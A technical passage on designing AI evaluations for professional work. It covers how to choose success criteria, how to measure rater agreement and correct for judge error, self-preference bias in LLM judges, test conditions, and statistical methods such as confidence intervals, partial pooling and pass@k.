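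The 45.5% is an average score, not the share of changes that a maintainer would accept. An output can clear every blocking criterion and still lose points elsewhere, so the share that cleared them must be at least 45.5% and is probably higher. The maintainers wrote their criteria in advance and did not decide whether to accept each output, so the benchmark predicts acceptance but does not measure it directly.

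Acceptance works best as a measure of success when the person accepting the work can judge it. A maintainer can read the code and will have to deal with any problems it causes later. A client may be delighted with a will whose defects appear only after the client's death. For work like this, a suite's builder should define success as a supervising lawyer's approval of the draft rather than the client's satisfaction.

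### Matching the criterion to the claim

Evaluation builders should start with the claim they hope to publish, then choose a success criterion that could prove it wrong. The table shows this approach for legal drafting.

| Claim | Criterion | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm can send the model's drafts to clients unedited | Usable without edits | Rate of severe errors |
| The model drafts as well as the firm's lawyers | Comparison with those lawyers' drafts | Ties, and how bad the losses were |
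| The drafts contain everything they should | Rubric with blocking criteria | Which criteria the model missed |
| The model divides an estate into the correct shares | Automatic check | Correct answers that failed, and the cheating rate |
| The firm's partners would sign off the drafts | Acceptance by the partners | Whether the model could revise after comments |

A mismatch between a claim and the bar for success can make a model look better or worse than it is. A model whose outputs are minimally sufficient on 60% of tasks may match professionals on fewer of them, and one with a 39% win rate may still produce usable work in some of the other 61% of cases. A claim that a model helps lawyers needs a lower bar than any in the table, because even a draft rated 5 on the MIT scale may be a useful start.

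A suite can also combine criteria. A legal suite, for example, could use a program to check the arithmetic, a rubric to check the contents, and a lawyer to decide whether the draft is usable and free of severe errors. The builders would then have to say whether an output must pass all three.

Builders should publish the original ratings alongside the pass rate, so that a firm that needs work of average quality can recalculate the result with a passing score of 8.

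## Choosing raters and measuring their agreement

A model's pass rate depends partly on who grades its outputs. If two lawyers often disagree about whether the same will is acceptable, the model's score depends partly on which of them read each draft. Evaluation builders therefore need raters who can judge the work, a second rating for at least some outputs, and an estimate of how much rating errors distort the results.

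### Professionals and online workers

Patwardhan and colleagues report that each blind comparison in GDPval took a professional from the relevant occupation over an hour on average. For each of the 220 public items, three experts graded each of three outputs from every model, which makes nine comparisons per item and 1,980 per model. They put the average cost of an expert's review at $86, so grading a single model could cost up to about $170,000.

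The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's outputs often contained em dashes, Claude's often used the first person, and Grok's occasionally mentioned Grok by name. An expert who disliked AI-written work could sometimes have recognized it and marked it down.

The MIT survey, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, recruited its raters through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Raters had to live in the United States and have six months' experience in the occupation. The researchers excluded the 11.6% of participants who failed more than one of four attention checks. They also removed people who rushed, contradicted themselves or gave nearly the same rating to everything. In total, they discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected.

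This filtering probably removed many careless ratings, but the rule against repetitive ratings could also exclude an honest worker who found five answers equally good. The researchers verified the work history of some participants, whose responses did not differ meaningfully from the rest.

A bigger weakness is that only one worker rated the five outputs for each test item. The survey's 12,078 items produced 60,390 outputs but only 60,845 ratings, so almost no output received a second rating, and nobody can estimate from these data how often two workers would have agreed. Using one rater per output allowed a broader survey, since using three would have tripled the number of ratings needed.

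A small overlap between raters would have been enough to measure agreement in the MIT survey. Having a second worker rate 5% of the items would have added only about 3,000 ratings. *iRULER* (2026), a study of writing feedback, used a partial overlap in which two English tutors both rated 24 of the 96 essays and divided the other 72.

### GDPval's agreement figures

Patwardhan and colleagues give an output a score of 1 if the rater prefers it to the professional's version, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the rater prefers the professional's. For two raters with scores H₁ and H₂,

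agreement = the average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two identical verdicts count as 1, a tie paired with a win or a loss counts as 0.5, and two opposite verdicts count as 0. By this measure, human experts' agreement averaged 70.8% with each other and 65.7% with an LLM judge that OpenAI built on GPT-5.

Both figures look better than they are, because two raters would often agree even if they never opened the files. Suppose each hands out 35% wins, 10% ties and 55% losses at random. They give the same verdict with probability 0.35² + 0.10² + 0.55² = 43.5%. Exactly one of them chooses a tie with probability 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 18%, which counts half and adds another 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 52.5%. The usual correction is

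corrected agreement = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

For the human experts this gives (0.708 − 0.525) ÷ 0.475 ≈ 0.39, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

If the LLM judge gives verdicts in the same proportions, its corrected agreement with the experts is about 0.28. The paper describes the judge's agreement with the experts as only 5% below their agreement with each other, but after the correction it is more than a quarter below.

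Chance also helps explain why raw agreement was highest for the weakest models. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. If another 5% were ties, two raters who guessed in those proportions would agree about 70% of the time. High agreement on a weak model's outputs is therefore poor evidence that the raters were careful.

### Kappa, alpha and intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa applies this correction to two raters who sort outputs into categories, such as pass and fail. Its value can fall even as raw agreement rises. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of judgements, and kappa was 0.51. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, had three language models sort the benchmark's scoring criteria into types. The models agreed 80% of the time, but kappa was only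 about 0.43, because most criteria belonged to one type and chance agreement was 65%. (They used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.)

Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa for GDPval. They argue that such statistics are "less directly applicable" because the scores are ordinal, meaning that they have an order. This is a fair objection to the plain version, which treats a tie and a win as just as far apart as a loss and a win. But weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights, two ratings earn

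credit = 1 − (steps apart ÷ largest possible number of steps)

GDPval's measure gives a pair of verdicts 0.5 if they are one step apart on the scale of loss, tie and win, and 0 if they are two steps apart. Linearly weighted kappa is the same measure corrected for chance, so OpenAI could have reported it without changing its method. The 0.39 above is an example. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tests a policy chatbot for students, uses linearly weighted kappa on a similar three-point scale.

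| Statistic | Raters | Kind of score | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Categories | Treats every disagreement as equally serious |
| Weighted kappa | Two | Ordered categories | The result depends on the weights |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number, even if each rates only some outputs | Any | The builder must choose how to measure disagreement |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more | Numbers | Some versions ignore differences in strictness |

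Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance). It works better than Cohen's kappa for most evaluation suites because the same two people rarely rate every item.

Measured agreement can depend on the rating scale as well as the statistic. In *RECITE* (2026), ten experts and an LLM judge rated revised eligibility criteria. On a scale from 0 to 4, weighted kappa between the judge and the experts was 0.69, within the range found between pairs of experts. On a yes-or-no judgement of the same work, kappa was only 0.29, with a wide margin of error. A builder who publishes a pass rate should therefore report agreement on passing, even if agreement on the full scale is higher.

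Intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs rather than between the raters. Bedi and colleagues used it to check MedHELM's jury, a panel of three language models that scores open-ended answers. They compared the jury's scores with clinicians' scores and with ROUGE-L and BERTScore, two simple measures of how closely an answer's text resembles a reference answer.

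| Agreement with clinicians | Both sets | Clinical notes | Patient questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM jury | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Other clinicians | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

The evidence that the jury is a valid stand-in for clinicians is weaker than Bedi and colleagues' conclusion suggests. On clinical notes the jury did worse than other clinicians, and on each set one of the text measures did better than the jury. The comparison used only 56 answers, and the confidence interval for the jury's 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69.

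They also rescaled each rater's scores to the same average and spread before comparing them, so a jury that scored every answer one point too high would have had the same correlation. The result supports using the jury to rank answers, but it cannot show that the jury sets the threshold between passing and failing correctly.

The *Nature Medicine* version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), adds that on 12 of 13 datasets, all the combinations of jury members picked the same best and worst models. This makes the rankings more trustworthy, though jury members that share a bias would also agree.

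### How rating errors distort a pass rate

Errors by raters do not simply cancel out. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that a rater passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that a rater fails. If the true pass rate is p, then

observed pass rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.85. This is realistic, since two such raters with independent errors would agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, about as often as the physicians in *JHealthBench-L*. A model that truly passes 90% of its drafts then appears to pass

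0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78%

and a model that truly passes 30% appears to pass 36%. The errors penalize the strong model and flatter the weak one, and the gap between them shrinks from 60 percentage points to 42.

These rating errors can change which tasks a model passes. If a suite requires an 80% pass rate, the model with a true rate of 90% fails the task, because it would need a true rate of about 93% to appear to reach 80%. Even a perfect model could not appear to exceed 85%. If the MIT survey's workers made errors at this rate, its projected success rates of 88–97% by 2030 could never appear in its ratings.

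Real raters often make one kind of error more than the other. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of their verdicts on answers to legal questions. The published counts imply that the judge had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97. Humans considered 72.0% of the answers correct, but the judge passed only 62.1%. It tended to reject answers that were accurate but left out some detail.

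Builders can reverse the distortion if they know the two error rates:

true pass rate = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first model, (0.78 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ 0.70 = 90%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it as the classic way to estimate how common something is from imperfect measurements. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) proposed it for language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Builders count the judge's errors on a sample of outputs that have trusted human verdicts, then apply the formula to the rest.

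The corrected figure is only as good as that sample. If builders estimated both error rates slightly wrong, at 0.80 instead of 0.85, they would correct 78% to 97%. If they estimated both at 0.90, they would get 85%. With a very large test set, the approximate 95% margin of error from the method of Lee and colleagues is

1.96 × √[(1 − p)² × spec(1 − spec) ÷ m₀ + p² × sens(1 − sens) ÷ m₁] ÷ (sens + spec − 1)

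where m₀ is the number of bad outputs in the sample and m₁ the number of good ones. With 100 of each, the corrected 90% has a margin of about nine percentage points either way. A sample of 180 good outputs and 20 bad ones would reduce this to about seven, because sensitivity matters more when most outputs are good. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide which kind of output to label more of.

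The formula also gives wrong results when a judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose two models both truly pass 60% of their drafts. The judge's sensitivity is 0.85 for both, but its specificity is 0.85 for the first and only 0.70 for the second, because the second model's bad drafts are more persuasive. The models appear to pass 57% and 63%. If the builders measured the judge's errors only on the first model, the correction gives 60% and 69%, which widens the apparent gap even though the true pass rates are equal.

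In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that a judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's, where 0 means the judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. In one subject, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Builders who compare models should therefore check the judge on a sample of each model's answers. If the value is close to 0, they need a better judge, because no correction can fix the scores.

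### What several raters gain

Taking the majority verdict of several raters can reduce the distortion at its source, for example when each rater is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent.

| Raters per output | Majority is right | A true 90% appears as | A true 30% appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 78% | 36% |
| 3 | 94% | 85% | 32% |
| 5 | 97% | 88% | 31% |

Moving from one rater to three removes more than half of the distortion, and adding another two removes much less. This works only if builders combine the votes on each output into one verdict. If they average all the individual votes instead, the strong model still appears to pass 78% of its drafts, however many raters they hire.

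Adding raters helps less when they make the same mistakes. If a will contains a defect that only a tax specialist would notice, five general lawyers will probably all miss it. For such work, one specialist is more useful than several additional generalists.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) illustrates the gain from combining real raters. The study checked whether summaries of patients' records contained particular facts, using the majority verdict of seven physicians as the standard. A single physician reached a kappa of 0.67 against this standard, while a jury of ten language models reached 0.81. The confidence intervals overlap, and checking whether a fact is present is easier than judging whether a summary is good enough to use. However, the jury agreed with the physicians' majority much better than any of its members did alone.

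### Errors and differences in professional standards

The correction and the majority vote both assume that each output has a right verdict, which is only sometimes true. A lawyer who passes a will because she overlooked the new spouse's claim on the estate has made an error, and would probably change her mind once a colleague pointed it out. But if one lawyer insists on traditional wording and another wants plain English, neither is mistaken, and a majority vote would only show which preference was more common among the lawyers the builders hired.

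Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements in which 186 physicians decided whether a model's answer met a HealthBench criterion. Physicians who judged the same answer disagreed in 22.5% of cases. A few unusually strict or lenient physicians accounted for little of this disagreement. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

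Neither the physician nor the criterion explained the remaining 81.8% of the variation. That share includes real differences between good and bad answers, as well as any inconsistency in a physician's own judgement, which Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure because nobody rated the same answer twice. They therefore go too far in treating the 81.8% as a sign that the limit on agreement is largely structural.

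One study found that the odds of raters disagreeing were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, but no higher than usual when the medicine itself was uncertain. Some apparent differences in professional standards may therefore come from poorly written test items, which builders can fix.

Training does not always bring raters into close agreement. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.45–0.64 after several rounds of practice at applying the scale consistently.

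Builders can learn more about a disagreement in three steps.

1. Ask both raters to write down their reasons before they see each other's verdicts.
2. Show each rater the other's reasons and let them revise. Errors should mostly disappear at this stage, while differences in standards should remain. A senior colleague should not take part, because people may defer to rank.
3. Have some raters judge the same outputs again a few weeks later, without their earlier scores. If they often disagree with themselves, the problem is inconsistency.

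If raters' standards still differ, builders can publish a pass rate for each standard. A law firm whose partners insist on traditional wording can then use the pass rate for the stricter one.

### LLM judges and their own outputs

An LLM judge costs far less than a professional and can score every output, but it may favour its own. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their GPT-5 judge agreed less with human experts on outputs from OpenAI's more capable models. Such bias is a particular problem when a company uses its own model to compare its models with competitors'.

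A model that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or it may have written the best answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by comparing how different models ranked the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions that physicians had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with authorship hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. All eight showed this bias, including those whose answers ranked near the bottom, and it appeared both with and without a scoring rubric.

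A model may score its own answers too highly because it favors its own output, or because it makes the same mistake when answering and grading. For example, a model that wrongly classifies a drug as safe may recommend it and then give a high score to an answer that recommends it.

Language-model judges can favor their own outputs even when the criteria are precise. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contained commas. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to mark the criterion as met if the output was their own. On HealthBench, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. The bias was worst when a judge compared two outputs directly, as GDPval's judge does.

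The bias varies from judge to judge. On HealthBench, Llama 4 Maverick graded its own outputs more harshly than those of unrelated models. A majority vote of five judges from different developers was less biased than the individual judges, but still biased.

The evidence on whether LLM judges favor their own output is mixed. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written text, so there was no writing style to recognize. Self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality and each judge's strictness. However, judges scored selections higher when they were labelled as the judge's own and lower when they were labelled as another's, even if the labels were false.

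Ansari and colleagues found that labels had almost the opposite effect, with model names slightly weakening self-preference. This may be because a judge doesn't always recognize its own model name, whereas Chae and colleagues told the judge directly that an answer was its own. The two studies suggest that much of the bias comes from familiar style or content, so hiding the names is sensible but not enough to remove it.

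Choosing a judge that is not among the tested models helps, but the judge may still favour other models from its family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies this possibility using judges that never score their own outputs but do score those of other models from the same family. When the judge and a tested model come from the same developer, *JHealthBench-L* also reports that model's rank under a second judge.

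### Checking a judge against people

Because people do not agree perfectly with each other, a common test of a judge is whether it agrees with experts about as well as another expert would. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three senior physicians mark the same answers independently. It scored each physician against the verdict of the other two, with a fourth to settle any disagreement, and used the results as a baseline for the judge.

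The measure was macro-F1. For the verdict "met", F1 is

2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It is useful when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 90% of criteria are not met, a judge that always answers "not met" is right 90% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only about 0.47.

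Several model judges match the physician verdicts in HealthBench at least as well as physicians do. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a macro-F1 of 0.709 for the benchmark's original judge, GPT-4.1. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

Yet judges of similar quality can give different scores. When *MeditronFO* used the Gemma judge to grade a model that OpenAI had graded with GPT-4.1, the score was 6.4 points lower on one part of HealthBench and higher on two others. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even if each judge agrees with physicians as well as physicians agree with each other.

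The human level of agreement is also an easy standard to meet when people agree poorly. A judge can match a second rater who is often wrong, or match people on average but make more systematic errors. A human rater's random mistakes affect all models, while a judge biased toward long answers will consistently favour the model that writes them.

Builders should check an LLM judge against human graders on model outputs, because a judge checked only on human writing could fail on the text it is meant to score. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, compared an LLM judge with human graders of written case solutions. The judge's pass-or-fail verdicts agreed with those of blind reviewers at a kappa of 0.60, and its average score was almost identical to theirs. In a stricter test against a single expert, the judge was good enough to replace a reviewer on solutions written by people,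 but not on those written by language models.

The human raters must also give their verdicts before they see the judge's. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts and a judge scored the same answers separately. The judge was 6.4 percentage points more lenient on average, the rank correlation was 0.54, and only 40% of the paired scores were within ten points of each other. But the experts rated 96% of the judge's grading as acceptable or mainly acceptable. People seem to accept grades they would not have given, so their approval is weak evidence that a grade is right.

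For a legal suite, the builders could draw 200 drafts at random from each model and have two lawyers grade each draft separately, with a third to settle disagreements. This would show how often the lawyers agree and the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model. The check will miss an invalid draft that both lawyers and the judge pass, so builders should still send some unanimous passes to a specialist. They also need to repeat the check whenever they change the judge or add a model, because the judge may make different errors on a new model's drafts.

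## Running the models and estimating how many tasks they can do

Once the raters are in place, the builders run the models. The same model can get quite different scores on the same items, depending on its tools, settings and instructions. The builders then use thousands of passes and failures to estimate how many tasks each model can do, which is easy to get wrong when each task has only a few items.

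### Test conditions

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues gave OpenAI's models web search, a code interpreter and extra software packages. They ran Claude through its own app so it could use a new file-creation feature. The results therefore compare products as customers might use them, not the underlying models alone.

Tools can change a score even when the model stays the same. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared ways of connecting agents to software, using tasks that included the 480 banking, consulting and legal tasks in *APEX-Agents* (2026). Agents with a command line scored higher than agents without one in every comparison.

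The prompt also affects a model's score. The revised prompt for GPT-5 raised its win rate on GDPval by five points. It also raised the share of agents that inspected their work visually from 15% to 97%, and cut the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. A builder who writes such a prompt for one model and gives its competitors a plain one will exaggerate the first model's lead. The MIT researchers gave all 41 models the same prompt and default settings, which is simple and fair but can underestimate a model that needs different instructions.

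Reasoning effort and temperature also affect scores. Reasoning effort controls how long a model works on a problem before answering, and raising it improved the GDPval scores of both o3 and GPT-5. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 31.4% of the problems at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. Builders sometimes choose zero to make results repeatable, but scores at zero still varied from run to run.

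Builders should record at least the following:

- the exact version of the model and the date of the run
- the full prompt, including any standing instructions
- the tools, software, files and internet access available
- the reasoning effort, the temperature, and any limits on time, cost or length
- the number of attempts at each item, and how the builders chose among them
- the number of runs that crashed, and whether these count as failures

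The number of attempts behind a score is easy to overlook. In one GDPval experiment, GPT-5 produced four versions of each deliverable and a GPT-5 judge picked the best. The resulting score reflects four attempts plus a judge, at roughly four times the cost of a single attempt.

### A mean pass rate is not a share of tasks passed

Suppose two models each attempt ten tasks, and a task counts as passed if the model's pass rate on it is at least 80%.

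| | Pass rates | Mean pass rate | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% on all ten tasks | 60% | 0 of 10 |
| Model B | 100% on six tasks, 0% on four | 60% | 6 of 10 |

With a bar of 50%, Model A would pass all ten tasks and Model B would pass six. In general, a model that averages 60% across tasks could pass anywhere from none to 75% of them at an 80% bar. It would pass 75% if it scored exactly 80% on three-quarters of the tasks and zero on the rest.

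The MIT survey's 60% is an average over outputs, so models may not be able to do 60% of the tasks reliably. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* also estimates how long a task can be before frontier models' average success drops below a given level. For 60% success, that length was already about 1.5 hours in the second quarter of 2024, but for 80% it stayed at or below about five minutes through the third quarter of 2025.

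Models may still succeed at least 80% of the time on some longer tasks, because the estimate averages over all tasks of the same length. By late 2025, frontier models succeeded on just over 70% of 1.5-hour tasks. They could have reached that average by always succeeding at about seven in ten of these tasks and always failing at the rest.

### The effect of having few items

A model can also clear the bar by luck. If its true pass rate on a task is 60%, the chance that it passes at least four of five items is

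5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.34

or 34%. The table gives the chance of clearing an 80% bar for different numbers of items.

| True pass rate | 4 of 5 | 8 of 10 | 16 of 20 | 40 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 34% | 17% | 5% | Under 1% |
| 80% | 74% | 68% | 63% | 58% |
| 90% | 92% | 93% | 96% | 99% |

With five items per task, Model A would on average appear to pass 3.4 of its ten tasks, although its true rate is below the bar on all of them. Model B would still pass exactly six. Testing few items per task therefore inflates the share of tasks passed when many true rates are somewhat below the bar, and deflates it when many are somewhat above.

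Even a perfect score on five items is weak evidence, since a model with a true pass rate of 80% would get all five right about a third of the time. A model needs at least 14 passes in a row to show with 95% confidence that its true pass rate is above 80%.

### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval gives a range of true pass rates that fit the result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the standard formula for evaluations:

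95% interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the observed pass rate and n the number of items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that this method usually gives intervals that are much too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. That describes nearly every individual task in the suites discussed here. One common alternative is the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is

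[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Standard formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 40 of 50 | 69% to 91% | 67% to 89% |

The standard formula for a confidence interval gives an upper limit above 100% when a model passes eight items out of ten, and an interval of zero width when it passes all ten. With 50 items, the two methods give nearly the same interval.

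Builders also have to decide which accuracy they are estimating. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's exact items from accuracy on the wider population of similar items. The second estimate has a wider interval because the builders could have drawn other items. Two models may therefore differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population, according to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*. The wider population is what matters to a law firm, for example, because the firm will give the model new wills.

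When two models attempt the same items, builders can compare them item by item, which is more precise than comparing two separate averages. Suppose Model C passes 150 of 200 items and Model D passes 138, a lead of six percentage points. Treating the results as separate samples gives a margin of error of about nine points on the lead, so it could be due to chance. But if the models disagree on only 28 items, and C passes 20 of those, comparing item by item reduces the margin to about five points, and the lead is statistically significant. Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because it needs no extra data.

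### Items and ratings that are not independent

These intervals assume that every item is separate evidence. If five lease items come from the same client's file, a model that misreads the file may fail all five. The usual correction is

effective number of items = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of items from each source and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. Ten lease items from two clients' files, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth only 10 ÷ 3 = 3.3 independent items.

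Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates behind a set of maths problems affects the reliability of its scores. Scores on sets of 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.24 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the correct score only 51% of the time.

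The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where problems from the same software project have less in common. Forty problems from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 drawn at random. A suite with only one or two sources per task cannot measure the correlation well from its own results. However, Qiu found that results from ten earlier systems predicted the typical loss of precision well, provided the problems came from at least two projects.

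Repeated attempts at the same item are also correlated. In an example from Miller, the chances of solving each item are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Compared with one attempt per item, two attempts reduce the variance of the score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds. By the same calculation, ten items with five attempts each are about as informative as 21 items with one attempt each, so the 50 outputs should not be counted as 50 items.

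Ratings cluster too. In the MIT survey, a strict worker lowered all five scores for an item, so the researchers widened their margins of error. A suite with a single LLM judge has the same problem across all its items, and adding more items does not remove it. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors in two applications were 53–70% too small when they excluded sources of variation such as the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt.

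### Partial pooling

Builders who cannot afford more items can borrow strength from similar tasks. Partial pooling moves each task's pass rate towards the average of its group, and moves it further when the task has fewer items. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) derives a simple version:

pooled rate = group mean + w × (observed rate − group mean)

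w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

τ² is the variance of the true rates across tasks, and σ² is the variance due to chance in one task's observed rate. Suppose the true rates in a group of legal tasks have a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so τ² = 0.0225. For a task with n items, σ² is roughly 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ n. A model that passes 80% of the drafting items then gets the following pooled rates.

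| Result on drafting | Weight on the task's own result | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 32% | 66% |
| 8 of 10 | 48% | 70% |
| 40 of 50 | 82% | 76% |

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a statistical framework from AISI, recommends models that estimate these weights from the data, particularly when an evaluation has fewer than about 20 data points.

Pooling works badly for a task that is unlike the rest of its group. If a model can almost never draft a patent application and fails all five items, the formula still gives a pooled rate of 41% for that task. Builders should therefore group tasks by the work they involve and also show the unpooled results.

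Pooled rates also work poorly for counting tasks above a bar. In this example, five passes out of five give a pooled rate of only 73%, so no task with five items can reach 80%. Yet if the true rates follow a bell curve, about 9% of them are above 80%. It is better to estimate the probability that each task's true rate exceeds the bar and then add up the probabilities. By the same approximation, a task with four passes out of five has a 14% chance of having a true rate above 80%, so 100 such tasks add about 14 to the total, whereas a plain count based on raw pass rates would add all 100.

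### What existing designs can support

| Suite | Items | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| MIT survey | One or two per task, with 5 of 41 models on each | Averages for job families, across models |
| GDPval's public set | Five per occupation | An average across all 44 occupations |
| ECONEVALS | 50 per detailed work activity | Finding large differences between models on one activity |

The MIT survey has one item for each of 1,313 tasks and two for each of the other 5,335. Legal work received 600 ratings, enough for a rough average across models. But with only about 15 ratings per model, the survey provides little evidence of how well any particular model does legal work, and almost none of how well it drafts wills.

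For each model, GDPval's public set has 45 expert verdicts per occupation, but they cover only five items, so replacing one item could change an occupation's win rate by up to 20 percentage points. The average across all 220 items is much more precise, with a margin of error of at most about seven points.

ECONEVALS has far more items per category, but 50 are often too few to separate models of similar strength. Wan and colleagues built 143 benchmarks from real conversations, and a model was clearly first on only 37 of them. That model was gpt-oss-120b on 35 of the 37. They counted a model as clearly first only if its confidence interval overlapped with no other model's. This rule is stricter than necessary, and comparing the models item by item would probably have produced more clear winners.

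The best design depends on whether the claim is about the whole domain or individual tasks. Suppose a builder is limited to 1,000 items, and true pass rates vary across tasks as in the pooling example. Using two items for each of 500 randomly chosen tasks estimates the domain's mean pass rate to within about three percentage points, while using 50 items for each of 20 tasks estimates it only to within about seven. But only the second design gives useful results for individual tasks.

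### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A score from a single run can be very misleading. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. Averages over many items vary less, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's best and worst runs on the same 500 problems could still differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An apparent improvement of two or three points in a single run may therefore be noise.

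Builders who run each item several times can report two further measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If c of n attempts at an item succeeded, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If six of ten drafts of a will are good, the chance of at least one good draft in three is 1 − 4/120 = 97%, while the chance that all three are good is 20/120 = 17%. Builders then average these figures over the items.

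The two measures also help distinguish a model that is inconsistent on each item from one that does some items well and others badly. Over five attempts, Model A would succeed every time on 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of items, compared with 60% for Model B. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that when success rates vary across items, average pass^k is higher than the mean pass rate raised to the power k.

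One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of problems on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. If every problem had been equally hard for it, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. Some problems must therefore have been consistently easy for the agent and others close to impossible.

Pass@k suits work where good outputs are easy to recognize, such as code with reliable tests. It is a poor measure for drafting wills, because a lawyer would have to read every draft to find a good one. When nobody will check each output, pass^k is more relevant. The two scores can differ widely on professional work. In the January 2026 results from *APEX-Agents*, the best model by pass@8 succeeded at least once on 40.0% of tasks, while the best by pass^8 succeeded all eight times on 13.4%. Newer models may do much better.

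The success criterion also affects these measures. When *Claw-Eval* (2026) ranked models by success on all three attempts, raising the passing score from 0.75 to 0.90 changed the order of roughly one in eight pairs of models.

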